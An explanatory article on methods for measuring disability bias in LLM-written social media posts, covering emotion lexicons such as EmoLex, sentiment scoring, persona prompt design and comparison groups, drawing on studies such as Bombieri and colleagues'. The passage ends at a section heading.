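# Measuring disability bias in LLM-generated text by comparing emotion categories with non-disabled comparison groups

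## What disability bias in generated text is, and why emotions are used to measure it

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write stories, biographies and social media posts on request, and some of that text is about disabled people. Disability bias in generated text is a tendency to portray disabled people less favourably than others, or to misrepresent them. To look for this bias, researchers often have a model write one set of texts from prompts that name a disability (the disabled condition) and another from prompts that say only "a person" (the generic condition). They then compare how much anger, fear, sadness, joy and other emotion the two sets contain.

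*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) includes two posts that show the kind of difference at issue, both written by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. When asked to imagine being a person with autism, the model wrote about overwhelming noise, uncomfortable textures and the need for quiet after company. It then wrote, "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents", and called for a more inclusive world. When asked to imagine being "a person", it described a yoga session, a mountain of laundry, some freelance work and a pasta dinner at sunset, which it called the "Perfect ending to a perfect day."

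Neither post contains an insult. The autistic persona's post describes more difficulties and expresses more pride, while the generic persona's post mentions a job and a dinner. Whether that amounts to bias depends partly on what the model was asked to write about. The prompts varied the task as well as the person, and Bombieri and colleagues do not say which task produced each excerpt. The first post reads like an answer to a request for experiences of disability, and the second like an account of a day. Even if the task were the same, someone would still have to decide which differences are objectionable.

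### Worse treatment and false portrayal

The usual definition of disability bias comes from anti-discrimination law and practice. *A Study of Implicit Language Model Bias Against People With Disabilities* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2022) uses the Australian Human Rights Commission's version, in which disability bias occurs when a disabled person is treated less favourably than a person without the disability would be in the same or similar circumstances. This fits a hiring tool that ranks a CV lower because it mentions a disability, but it fits an invented social media post less well, because the post isn't a decision about anyone. To apply the definition to generated text, researchers in effect treat the prompt as the circumstances and the way the text portrays the person as the treatment. They change the words that name the disability and check whether the portrayal gets worse.

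One form of bias in generated text is negative framing, which means associating a group with sadness, fear, struggle or loss more than a comparison group without good reason. Sometimes there is a good reason. For example, *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* includes a persona with depression, and a post in that voice has an obvious reason to mention sadness.

Many critics think the definition is too narrow because a flattering portrayal can still harm people. *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2025), also counts misrepresentation through biased associations as disability bias. The researchers argue that relentless optimism leads society to praise disabled people's efforts when it could be removing the obstacles that make those efforts necessary.

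The wider definition also changes what a researcher has to measure. Less favourable treatment can be measured by comparing text about disabled people with text from the generic condition. Misrepresentation is a mismatch between the text and disabled people's lives, so measuring it requires some record of how they describe themselves. The two comparisons can give different results for the same post. The generic persona's "perfect day" is hardly realistic either, so a model could idealise everyone equally and still misrepresent disabled people.

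### Where the difficulty lies

Critics of flattering portraits of disabled people usually rely on a distinction between the medical and social models of disability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice*, the medical model attributes the limits disabled people face mainly or wholly to their impairments, which are features of the body or mind such as blindness. Social models attribute these limits to the relation between a person and their surroundings. For example, a wheelchair user cannot enter a building because it has stairs and no ramp. The social model grew out of disability activism in the 1960s and 1970s, and activists used it to argue for changing buildings and institutions instead of patients.

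This distinction affects how we interpret emotion in generated text. Suppose an LLM writes a post in which a blind person is furious at a website that screen readers can't read. Under the medical model, the anger is another negative effect of blindness. Under the social model, it is a reasonable response to bad design, and an LLM that never wrote such a post would be leaving out something true. Counting angry words gives the same result under either interpretation.

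### Inspiration and tragedy

Idealisation is portraying a group as more positive, admirable or contented than its members' lives warrant. Its best-known form in disability politics is inspiration porn, a term the Australian comedian and activist Stella Young brought into use in 2012. Watershed's *Disability Inspiration Porn* (2012) relays Young's description of it as a picture of a disabled person, often a child, doing something entirely ordinary, such as running or drawing, with a motivational caption.

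In the 2014 talk *I'm not your inspiration, thank you very much*, Young said she used the word "porn" for inspirational images of disabled people because they objectify disabled people for the benefit of non-disabled people. The images are meant to make viewers think that their own lives could be worse. When Young was nominated for a community achievement award at fifteen, her parents objected that she had not achieved anything. Years later, when Young was teaching a lesson on defamation law, a pupil asked after twenty minutes when the motivational speech would start. Young agreed that disabled people overcome things, but not that those things are their own bodies. The talk gives stairs as an example of a barrier that smiling does not remove.

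In 2016, the disability scholar Jan Grue proposed a tighter definition, in which inspiration porn usually shows impairment as a visible or symbolic bodily deficit in one person, which that person can and must overcome through physical prowess. Grue also noted that inspiration porn looks like a product of the medical model but shares much with the disability movement's own language of empowerment and affirmation. This overlap makes it hard to detect by vocabulary. The word "proud", for example, may appear in a caption aimed at non-disabled viewers or be used sincerely by a blind person.

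Two related terms, toxic positivity and overcompensation, often appear alongside these. Bombieri and colleagues define toxic positivity as positive language that denies or plays down experiences of marginalisation, treating optimism as a substitute for dealing with injustice. Overcompensation occurs when a model, in avoiding negative bias, exaggerates in the other direction. This term includes a claim about cause, which nobody can establish from the text alone. Bombieri and colleagues think the likely cause is the training and filtering that companies use to keep answers inoffensive, but they did not test this by comparing models with and without these measures.

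The older complaint is that newspapers, films and charity appeals have long presented disability as a tragedy or a burden, and disabled people as objects of pity. Activists sometimes describe pity and heroism as two sides of a trap. Both depend on seeing disability as a calamity, because living an ordinary life with a disability would not otherwise seem heroic. A single generated post can therefore contain both, starting with suffering and ending with triumph.

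Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge that one disabled person might like being portrayed as a model of resilience, while another might find it disrespectful to real pain.

### From hostile associations to cheerful text

Early research on disability bias found that mentioning a disability could make a sentence score as more toxic, and gave little sign that excessive cheerfulness would become a problem. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) tested short sentences with Perspective, a tool that rates the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 1. "I am a person" scored 0.08 and "I am a tall person" 0.03, while "I am a blind person" scored 0.39, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. The average effect was smaller. When the team replaced a pronoun with a disability phrase in 1,000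 sentences from Reddit, scores rose by an average of 0.007 for phrases that published guidelines recommend and 0.057 for phrases they advise against.

The same team tested BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. They gave it sentences such as "a deaf person is ___", took its ten most likely words, and scored each one for sentiment in the sentence "A person is ___", so that the name of the disability could not lower the score. For most of the disability phrases, a larger share of the words were negative than when no disability was mentioned. Training data is a plausible explanation, because in a large collection of online comments, those that mentioned mental illness referred unusually often to homelessness, guns and drugs. *Unpacking the Interdependent Systems of Discrimination* (Hassan, Huenerfauth and Alm, 2021) extended the work on BERT to disability in combination with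 gender and ethnicity.

Venkit and colleagues further examined what such systems associate with disability, including when no sentence mentions it. They studied eleven sets of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that one can add and subtract meanings. In one set, "good" plus "non-disabled" minus "disabled" gave "great", while swapping "disabled" and "non-disabled" gave "bad". They also had BERT and GPT-2, an early text generator, complete sentences. BERT completed "a man has" with "changed", and "a deafblind man has" with "died".

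Disability terms lowered the average sentiment of the completions by 0.06 for both models, on a scale from −1 to +1, while terms such as "non-disabled" raised it by 0.01. In the embeddings, however, the non-disability terms usually lowered the score too, and in one set by slightly more than the disability terms did. Venkit and colleagues suggest that this is because people rarely write "non-disabled" unless they are already discussing disability.

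Bombieri and colleagues report that Rong Li and colleagues, in *Decoding Ableism in Large Language Models* (2024), found that the chat models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote more positively about disability than earlier models had. Li and colleagues still warned of inspiration porn. *Marked Personas* (2023), by Myra Cheng, Esin Durmus and Dan Jurafsky, had already raised a similar concern about race and gender. GPT-4's descriptions of Black women were marked by words such as "strength" and "resilience", compliments that have long been offered in place of any remedy for poverty and inequality.

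In *Investigating Ableism in LLMs through Multi-turn Conversation*, Wu and Ebling (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini expand one-sentence biographies into five sentences, then said they had forgotten to mention that the person was deaf, blind or had another disability. They did this with 100 biographies for each of five kinds of disability. All the biographies scored as highly positive, and in several categories the disability versions scored slightly higher than the originals. By that measure, the models had, if anything, favoured disabled people. But the words that distinguished the new versions included "despite", "challenges", "barriers" and "resilience", which presented the person's career as something achieved in spite of a disability.

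Researchers have since tried to name such harms separately. *ABLEist* (2025), an audit of six models across 2,820 hiring scenarios, measures inspiration, superhumanisation (crediting disabled people with extraordinary powers) and tokenism alongside more overt ableism.

### Why eight emotions instead of one score

In this research, sentiment means a single score for a text, from negative to positive. Wu and Ebling's result suggests that this score can reveal little when nearly every text is upbeat. Part of the reason is how the score is calculated. Wu and Ebling used the sentiment program VADER, as did Venkit and colleagues and Bombieri and colleagues. VADER rates each emotive word, adjusts for things like negation, adds the ratings to get a total *s*, and converts the total to a score between −1 and +1 with the formula *s* / √(*s*² + 15).

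A post with fifteen positive words rated +2 each has a total of 30 and a score of 0.99. Adding five words of fear and grief rated −2 each lowers the total to 20 but the score only to 0.98, even though a quarter of the post's emotive words are now unhappy ones. Posts of a couple of hundred words, the usual length in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, can easily reach totals in this range, where the score barely changes.

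Sentiment programs also react to the mention of disability. In *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) ran several of these programs on sentences that matched except for the group they mentioned. On one template, VADER gave average scores of −0.31 and −0.18 to two groups of sentences about disabled people, and 0.00 to sentences about people without disabilities. So a lower score for a disabled persona may reflect the program's word ratings more than anything the model did.

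Counting emotions separately avoids the first of these problems but can still have the second. Fear and joy no longer cancel out, so a text with more of both looks different from a text with little of either. This is how Bombieri and colleagues could find that posts were almost uniformly positive in both conditions and still detect more sadness in the disabled one. Separate categories also show which negative emotion has increased. Extra sadness would fit the tragedy portrayal, but extra anger is harder to interpret because it might be hostility or a justified complaint about a missing ramp.

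The categories are usually anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. They come from a theory by the American psychologist Robert Plutchik, best known in its 1980 form. It holds that these eight emotions are basic and evolved because they helped animals deal with recurring problems of survival. Plutchik linked fear to escaping danger, and disgust to rejecting something harmful. He arranged the emotions in four pairs of opposites: joy and sadness, trust and disgust, fear and anger, anticipation and surprise. He treated other emotions as blends of these, such as love, which combines joy and trust. The scheme entered this research through EmoLex, a list of English words tagged with the eight emotions.

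Plutchik devised his eight emotions to explain behaviour, so they fit portrayals of social groups imperfectly. They don't include pity and inspiration, the two reactions that disability critics write about most, and which the reader feels more than the persona does. Researchers can also lose some of the benefit of having eight categories by regrouping them into positive and negative. Bombieri and colleagues count anticipation and surprise as positive, along with joy and trust. But anticipation and surprise are opposites in Plutchik's scheme, and neither is pleasant in itself, since a person can anticipate a diagnosis with dread or be surprised by one.

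## Prompts and comparison groups

The result depends on what researchers ask the model to write and which texts they compare, regardless of which emotions they count. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, the disabled and generic conditions differ in more than the mention of a disability. Some of the other differences would probably make the posts in the disabled condition sadder, regardless of what the models associate with disability.

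### The two sets of posts

Bombieri and colleagues built every prompt from one template, which begins "Imagine you are [PERSON]" and continues "Write a post on social media introducing yourself and [ACTIVITY]". For the disabled condition, the first slot held either "a person with a disability" or a person with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. The second slot held one of six activities. One was sharing experiences related to the disability, and the other five were ordinary uses of social media: sharing the day's emotions, thoughts or activities, asking the community something, and commenting on the day's events. The researchers ran each of the 36 resulting prompts ten times, producing 360 posts per model.

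The generic condition has only one persona, "a person", so the researchers ran each of its six prompts 60 times per model to match the other condition's total. Both conditions used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model that the researchers compressed to fit their hardware. Each condition has 1,080 posts. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

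The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each next word, to 1.0. At that setting, ten runs of a prompt give ten different posts, while near 0 they give almost the same post each time. Posts from the same prompt still have a lot in common, so 360 posts from 36 prompts carry less information than 360 posts from 360 prompts would.

The researchers kept the prompts short because they worried that detailed ones would steer the models towards particular topics and introduce stereotypes. That is reasonable, but a short prompt can also steer a model. If the only fact given for an introduction is, for example, that the person is deaf, a human ghostwriter would probably write about deafness. When the prompt describes the subject only as "a person", the model has to make up the details, and it often writes about hobbies and meals.

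### Where the conditions fail to match

Five of the six activities are the same in both conditions, and each model wrote 60 posts per activity in each condition. In the sixth, disabled personas share "the experiences related to your disability", while the generic persona shares "the experiences related to your status". The researchers presumably wanted a neutral substitute, but "a person" has no particular status, and the word could refer to marriage, immigration or a status update. "Related", "status" and "relevant" are among the ten emotion-linked words that most distinguish the generic posts from the disabled ones, which suggests that the models were repeating the prompt's odd wording. The disabled personas had a clear topic, which often involves hardship.

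The depression persona, whose posts have good reason to be sad, causes a similar problem, and it accounts for a sixth of the disabled posts. Because every persona contributes the same number of posts, the overall gap between the conditions is the plain average of the six personas' gaps:

overall gap = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄ + *g*₅ + *g*₆) / 6

Suppose sadness makes up 12 percentage points more of the emotion words in the depression posts than in the generic ones, and the other five personas show no difference. The overall gap would be 2 points, and the models would appear to associate disability in general with sadness. Bombieri and colleagues report results for each model but not for each disability, so readers can't tell whether something like this happened. The mismatched activity could affect the overall gap in the same way.

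For each model, 110 of the 360 disabled posts come from the depression persona, the prompt about experiences of disability, or both. These posts probably make the disabled condition more negative, and the researchers found a difference in that direction. The published gaps therefore probably overstate how much a model's tone changes when the only change to a prompt is an added disability. The size of the error is unknown, but anyone could check it using the posts and code that the team released. Leaving out the depression posts and the sixth activity would still leave 250 disabled and 300 generic posts per model.

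The disabled posts are also longer, with a reported average of about 238 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 178 for the generic posts. The 178 figure seems slightly wrong, because the generic average is higher than that for each of the three models, and the mean of those averages is 181. The disabled posts are 21% longer for GPT-4o-mini, 35% longer for Gemini and 37% longer for Mixtral.

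It is better to report post length alongside emotion than to force all posts to the same length, because the extra words in longer posts may contain the difference between groups. If a model describes an ordinary day and then adds a paragraph about inaccessible buildings, the post becomes both longer and more negative, and forcing equal lengths would hide this. Greater length does not automatically raise the share of a post's emotion words that express sadness, although it makes that share less noisy.

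### Markedness

Bombieri and colleagues call the generic persona "unmarked", a term from linguistics. A marked form adds something to the default, unmarked form, as English plurals usually add -s to the singular. Scholars later applied the idea to social groups. American texts often mention that someone is Black or Asian but seldom that someone is White, which treats being White as the normal case. The same is largely true of disability. A newspaper may describe someone as a blind lawyer, but hardly ever as a sighted one.

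In *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues turned this idea into a method for finding stereotypes without a predefined list. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe people from 15 groups, formed by combining five racial or ethnic categories with three genders. They used six wordings of the prompt, such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself", and collected 15 responses per wording for each group from each model, or 2,700 in total. They then looked for words that were significantly more common in descriptions of a marked group than in descriptions of the default. For Asian women, a word had to distinguish their descriptions from those of White people and from those of men.

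Researchers who use this method must choose the default in advance. Cheng and colleagues chose "White" and "man", citing evidence that text on the web treats both as the norm. Their prompts name these defaults, so a request for a White man contains a racial label just as a request for an Asian woman does. Bombieri and colleagues followed the same approach but compared a labelled persona with an unlabelled one. Their comparison therefore does not separate what a model associates with disability from how it responds to the mention of any trait.

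The drawback of naming the default group in a prompt is that it draws attention to a trait people rarely mention. "Pale", "freckles", "sunburn" and "privileges" were among the words that distinguished GPT-4's descriptions of White people, though few White people would introduce themselves that way. A persona "without a disability" might similarly write about being thankful for good health, which would add joy to the comparison group's text and widen the gap between the groups.

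### Is "a person" non-disabled?

The abstract of *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* reports that the models associate careers and entertainment with non-disabled people, although no prompt mentioned a non-disabled person. Some evidence supports treating the generic persona as non-disabled. The magazine Amplitude reports a study in which ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned a disability in only 3 of 120 descriptions of people whose disability status the prompts did not specify.

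*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) provides more indirect evidence, from a test of reasoning. ChatGPT-3.5 answered questions from 24 datasets on subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine while playing different personas. As "a physically-disabled person", it scored 33% lower than as "an able-bodied person" and at least 35% lower than as "Human", so the explicit and generic comparison groups gave similar results. The model also did about as well when playing a man, a woman or a Caucasian person as when playing "Human", which Gupta and colleagues take as a hint about how it interpreted that word. But they measured accuracy in a 2023 model, so the two comparison groups might still give different results for emotions in a current one.

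Even if the generic persona never has a disability, it is a particular kind of non-disabled person. Besides the Gemini post about yoga and pasta, Bombieri and colleagues published two more samples from the generic condition. One persona goes hiking and eats avocado toast with friends, and the other goes hiking, visits a museum and cooks with local ingredients. All three personas seem healthy and comfortably off. A disabled persona might sound gloomy next to them but ordinary next to a non-disabled nurse coming off a night shift. A gap from the generic condition can therefore show that naming a disability moves a model away from its default persona, but not that the model portrays disabled people as less happy than non-disabled people in general.

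### Other comparison groups

An explicit non-disabled condition tests that second claim more directly. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite sentences from Reddit in two ways, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a neurotypical (non-autistic) person addressing other neurotypical people. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, both versions were about 0.30 more positive than the originals. The autistic versions rose by 0.01 more than the neurotypical ones, a negligible difference. If the researchers had run only the autistic prompt, they could have mistaken the whole increase for idealisation of autistic people.

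The difference may be small partly because the models failed to do the task. Most of them gave nearly the same output for both personas, and for the autistic persona Mistral NeMo produced the heading "Rewritten Sentence:" with nothing after it. The models were also small, and rewriting text leaves less room for invention than writing an open-ended post. The prompts changed the audience as well as the writer, so even this design did not completely isolate the effect of the persona.

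Comparing disabled personas with another marked group can show how much of a portrayal is specific to disability. In Bombieri and colleagues' study, "proud" and "strength" distinguish the disabled posts from the generic ones. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025), the same two words, along with "resilience" and "justice", were typical of the self-descriptions that five open-weight models wrote for Black men. Models may therefore use some of the tone of the disabled posts for any group with a history of discrimination. If disabled and immigrant personas turned out to have similar emotions, the models could still be biased, because the similarity would suggest that they use much the same script for both groups.

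It also helps to know how much emotions vary when only the wording of a prompt changes. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) tested seven models with 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". In every model, answers varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases. An emotion study could include a similar control by using "a person", "someone" and "an individual". If sadness varied as much among those three prompts as it did between the deaf persona and "a person", the result for the deaf persona would be weak evidence that mentioning deafness caused the difference.

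Comparing model output with human-written text tests for misrepresentation, and it works best when people and models answer the same prompt. Cheng and colleagues reused a prompt from a study by Kambhatla and colleagues, who had asked Black and White Americans to describe themselves, and also to describe themselves as if they were of the other race. The descriptions that White participants wrote as if they were Black contained the most stereotypes. Bombieri and colleagues, however, used Reddit posts as their human baseline, and these were not answers to any prompt.

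A similar study of disability could give the social media prompt to blind people and to sighted people asked to imagine being blind. Comparing both groups' responses with a model's would show whether its account of blindness is closer to that of blind people or to what sighted people imagine.

### Posts, descriptions and stories

The kind of text also affects what an emotion count measures. In a first-person post, the emotions mostly belong to the persona. A third-person description adds a narrator, who can pity or admire the disabled person. Third-person descriptions are therefore better for studying the outsider's reactions that disability critics object to, but an emotion count cannot separate the narrator's feelings from the character's.

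Limited evidence suggests that switching between first and third person changes little else in the generated text. Cheng and colleagues used both and found no significant differences in the most distinctive words across their six prompts. Lutz and colleagues also found little difference between prompts beginning "You are" and "Think of".

Other changes had more effect. Models wrote less stereotyped text when the prompt implied a person's ethnicity through a surname, or when it presented race and gender as answers in an interview. A surname can't indicate a disability such as deafness, but an interview answer could. The groups also differed more in self-descriptions than in short social media bios, perhaps because longer texts have more room for distinctive words. Both studies examined race and gender, and neither measured the eight emotions, so their results may not apply to emotions in text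 about disability.

Refusals can also distort the comparison. When Cheng and colleagues tested an early version of ChatGPT, it appeared to refuse every plain request for a third-person description and about 70% of plain first-person requests. It never refused when the prompt told it to portray the group without naming the group. If a model refuses requests for one persona more often than another and the researcher discards the refusals, the remaining texts may not be typical.

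Stories are harder to compare because most plots need some trouble. Cheng and colleagues also generated 30 stories for each of their 15 groups. "Determined" and "worked hard" were typical of stories about marked groups, especially women of colour, while only neutral words such as "town" and "shop" distinguished the default groups. In one story, a White man saves up and travels the world. In another, an Asian woman succeeds at a technology company where she constantly has to prove herself. The second story would probably contain more negative emotion words, but the difference would come from the plot the model generated. To test whether the model describes the same events differently for different groups, a researcher would have to fix the plot, for example by having every character miss the last train home.

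### A matched design

A reader could repeat the experiment with most of these problems removed. The template and the five shared activities can stay. The sixth activity should be one any persona can do, such as "sharing an experience that changed you". With four wordings of each prompt and ten runs of each wording, each model would produce 6 × 4 × 10 = 240 posts per persona. The personas could be as follows.

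| Persona in the prompt | What it is for |
| --- | --- |
| "a person with autism", and the five other disabled personas | Disabled condition |
| "a person" | Generic condition |
| "a person without a disability" | Explicit non-disabled condition |
| "a left-handed person" | Effect of naming a trait with little stigma |
| "an immigrant" | Effect of naming another marked group |

These ten personas would produce 2,400 posts per model, compared with 720 in the original study. The results should show the gap between each disability and each comparison group for each activity, before any averaging. Average post length and the number of refusals should appear beside these gaps.

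Studies should report the overall average with and without the depression persona. For that persona, posts written by people with depression are a more useful comparison than posts generated for "a person". Prompts about experiences of disability are still worth running, but a non-disabled persona has no equivalent experience to share, so the generated posts should also be compared with posts written by people.

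Using several comparison groups makes the results easier to interpret. If posts by the blind persona contained more fear than posts by "a person", but no more than posts by "a left-handed person", the extra fear would probably come from naming any trait at all. If they contained more fear than posts by every comparison group, including the immigrant, there would be much stronger evidence that the model associates blindness itself with fear.

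## How emotion words are counted

To check whether a blind persona's posts contain more fear than a left-handed persona's, researchers need a rule for which words count towards fear. Bombieri and colleagues took theirs from EmoLex, a list of words tagged by emotion that more than two thousand people helped to compile. Counting the words is simple, but it is harder to determine what the tags mean and whether their errors cancel out when researchers compare two sets of texts.

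### Building EmoLex

EmoLex began as a survey, described in Mohammad and Turney's *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon* (2013). They submitted 10,170 terms, each in a particular sense, to Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online tasks for pay. A worker earned four cents for answering a dozen questions about one term. Workers first chose which of four words was closest in meaning to the term. For "startle", the options were "automobile", "shake", "honesty" and "entertain". Choosing "shake" suggested that the worker knew the word, and the option also indicated which sense to think about. Mohammad and Turney threw out the answers of workers who chose wrongly.

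The worker then rated the word as not at all, weakly, moderately or strongly associated with each of the eight emotions. Mohammad and Turney sought five workers per term. They counted "moderately" and "strongly" as yes and the other two answers as no, then used the majority answer. A word that every worker rated as weakly associated with sadness therefore does not count as a sadness word, and words moderately or strongly associated with sadness count equally.

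Mohammad and Turney asked workers which emotions a word is associated with, rather than which it evokes, because this produced more agreement. In a trial with about 2,100 terms, all five workers gave the same yes-or-no answer 61% of the time when asked about association and 56% when asked what the word evokes. Mohammad and Turney suspect that "evokes" leads people to draw on their own experiences. Because the tags record association, a word can count toward an emotion that the writer doesn't feel. "Shark" is associated with fear, but someone may use it to describe an enjoyable visit to an aquarium. Of the 8,883 terms that passed quality control, 54% had at least one emotion tag, but only 9% named an emotion. An emotion count therefore consists mostly of words for things, events and qualities that people connect with feelings.

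Some emotion tags are more reliable than others. Mohammad and Turney measured agreement between raters with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.39 for anger and sadness, 0.36 for joy, 0.32 for fear and 0.31 for disgust, but only 0.24 for trust, 0.18 for surprise and 0.14 for anticipation. Kappa may understate agreement here, because "no" was by far the most common answer. Even so, the three categories with the lowest agreement are among the four that Bombieri and colleagues group as positive, so their positive total is based on less consistent judgements than their negative total.

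The published list, National Research Council Canada's *NRC Word-Emotion Association Lexicon (aka EmoLex)*, has 14,182 words, more than the one in the paper. Each word has a 1 or a 0 for every emotion, and separate tags for positive and negative sentiment. The list no longer distinguishes between a word's senses, and according to its 2011 readme, a word receives every emotion associated with any of them. "Shout" therefore gets the same tags in "Give me a shout if you need any help" as in "a shout of rage".

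### From tags to shares

Bombieri and colleagues calculate an emotion share for each post. For post *p* and emotion *e*,

share(*e*, *p*) = *w*(*e*, *p*) / *w*(*p*)

where *w*(*e*, *p*) is the number of words in the post tagged with that emotion and *w*(*p*) is the number tagged with any emotion. They then average the shares over all *N* posts in a condition:

mean share(*e*) = [share(*e*, *p*₁) + … + share(*e*, *p*ₙ)] / *N*, with *n* = *N*

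In the passage "I was afraid the lift would be broken again. It was, and I was angry. I still got home happy", a lexicon might tag four words: "afraid" with fear; "broken" with anger, fear and sadness; "angry" with anger and disgust; and "happy" with joy, anticipation and trust. *w*(*p*) would then be 4. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding "I was glad, even delighted" if the lexicon tags both "glad" and "delighted" with joy alone.

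| Emotion | Words that count in the original | Original share | Share after the addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | broken, angry | 2/4 = 50% | 2/6 = 33% |
| Fear | afraid, broken | 2/4 = 50% | 2/6 = 33% |
| Sadness | broken | 1/4 = 25% | 1/6 = 17% |
| Disgust | angry | 1/4 = 25% | 1/6 = 17% |
| Joy | happy | 1/4 = 25% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Anticipation | happy | 1/4 = 25% | 1/6 = 17% |
| Trust | happy | 1/4 = 25% | 1/6 = 17% |
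| Surprise | none | 0% | 0% |

The original shares add up to 225% because the four words have nine tags between them and each tag counts in full. This total is correct, but the shares cannot be read as parts of a whole. A word such as "broken" also raises the counts for three negative emotions at once, so if anger, fear and sadness are all higher in one condition, the same few words may be responsible.

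The addition also lowers the anger share from 50% to 33%, even though the writer is just as angry about the lift as before. Similarly, if generic personas write more about hikes and dinners, their extra joy words can lower their sadness share, even if they use as many sad words as disabled personas do. Higher sadness and lower joy in the disabled condition may therefore both result from a single difference in the use of joy words.

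One way to correct for overlapping tags is to divide by the number of tags instead of words. Anger would then be 2/9, or 22%, and the eight shares would add up to 100%. Bombieri and colleagues seem to do something like this in a separate analysis of distinctive words, where the positive and negative percentages add up to exactly 100. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024), a study of language and mental health, drops any word tagged with both of the emotions being compared. In the passage about the lift, comparing anger with fear this way would mean ignoring "broken" and counting one word for each emotion.

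Averaging over posts gives every post the same weight, however few emotion words it contains. If one post has 1 sadness word out of 4 emotion words and another has 2 out of 40, their shares are 25% and 5%, and the average is 15%. Pooling the words first would give 3 out of 44, or about 7%. Equal weighting stops a few long posts from dominating the average, but makes it more sensitive to posts with few emotion words.

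### What a word count misses

EmoLex classifies words one at a time, as Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge. "I am not sad" counts as sadness. "My boss was furious that I asked for a ramp" and "I was furious that there was no ramp" both count as anger, although the disabled person is angry only in the second.

Negation could matter more for disability than for most subjects, because people who write about disability often reject other people's pity and have to mention it to do so. "Blindness is not a tragedy" contains the word "tragedy". In one published sample, Mixtral's persona with depression hopes that openness can "reduce stigma". "Stigma" is on the researchers' list of emotion-linked words, so hoping to reduce it counts the same as suffering from it. A model that argued against the tragic view of disability could therefore score as sadder than one that never mentioned that view.

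Word sense also causes errors. According to ISLRN's *NRC Emotion Lexicon*, a registry entry for a revised version of EmoLex, the original wrongly tags "stone" with anger and "mountain" with anticipation. The cheerful Gemini post about yoga and pasta mentions "a mountain of laundry", which would count as anticipation. Bombieri and colleagues found that "wont", an old-fashioned word for a habit, was one of the emotion-linked words typical of real disabled people's posts, but the Reddit users were almost certainly writing "won't" without the apostrophe.

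Researchers can catch some of these errors before counting. Mohammad (2022), in *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons*, advises them to check the most frequent tagged words in their texts and remove those that do not fit, including words whose tags reflect prejudice against a group. In text about disability, the names of the disabilities are the obvious candidates for removal. Mohammad also recommends describing results as differences in word use. "The disabled condition contains more sadness words" is a safer claim than "the disabled personas are sadder".

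### Does averaging fix the errors?

Defenders of word counting usually argue that it works for large groups of texts, even though it measures emotion poorly in any single text. Teodorescu and Mohammad (2022), in *Frustratingly Easy Sentiment Analysis of Text Streams*, tested this with tweets that people had already rated for anger, fear, joy or sadness. They averaged the human ratings and the lexicon scores separately for a group of neighbouring tweets, then moved the group along by one tweet and repeated the process. To check whether the two averages rose and fell together, they used a rank correlation, which equals 1 when both averages put the groups in exactly the same order.

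For single English tweets, the correlation was only in the mid-0.20s. For groups of 200 or 300 tweets in English, Arabic and Spanish, it ranged from the mid-0.80s to the high 0.90s. Overall positivity was easier to track than the separate emotions, and many correlations exceeded 0.9 with groups of 50. Mohammad later advised using at least 100 texts for many kinds of emotion and text. Bombieri and colleagues meet that minimum with 360 posts per model in each condition, but they have only 60 per model for each disability. Their posts are much longer than tweets, so 60 may well be enough.

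These numbers are impressive but hard to apply to disability bias. The human ratings covered four of the eight emotions, leaving out the three on which EmoLex's raters agreed least. The lexicon scores were also not the shares of emotion words that Bombieri and colleagues use. Finally, each group of 100 tweets shared 99 with the next.

Lexicons may also be less reliable when the differences between groups of texts are small. In a follow-up on positivity alone in *Evaluating Emotion Arcs Across Languages*, Teodorescu and Mohammad (2023) sorted the texts from most negative to most positive before grouping them. A lexicon that can distinguish the 100 most negative tweets from the 100 most positive might still not reliably distinguish two sets of positive posts. When they rearranged the texts to create sudden swings, correlations fell but stayed above 0.9 for groups of 100 or more. They warn that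 the method may miss small or brief changes.

The most serious objection concerns the kind of error that averaging removes. The measured gap between two conditions has three parts:

measured gap = true gap + (*b*₁ − *b*₂) + noise

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the lexicon's average errors in the disabled and comparison conditions. Suppose the sadness share of a single post is typically off by 10 percentage points in a random direction. With 360 independent posts in each condition, the random error in the gap shrinks to 10 × √(2/360), or about 0.7 points. But if phrases such as "not a tragedy" add 2 points to the disabled condition and nothing to the other, collecting more posts will not remove that 2-point error.

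Teodorescu and Mohammad simulated a rater that chose the right label out of seven only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. Its averages still matched the true ones almost perfectly in large groups. This is a favourable case because the errors are random, whereas a lexicon's errors depend on the words in the text, which differ between the two conditions. Validation on tweets therefore supports comparisons between texts on similar subjects better than comparisons between posts about disability and posts about hiking.

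### Other ways to count words

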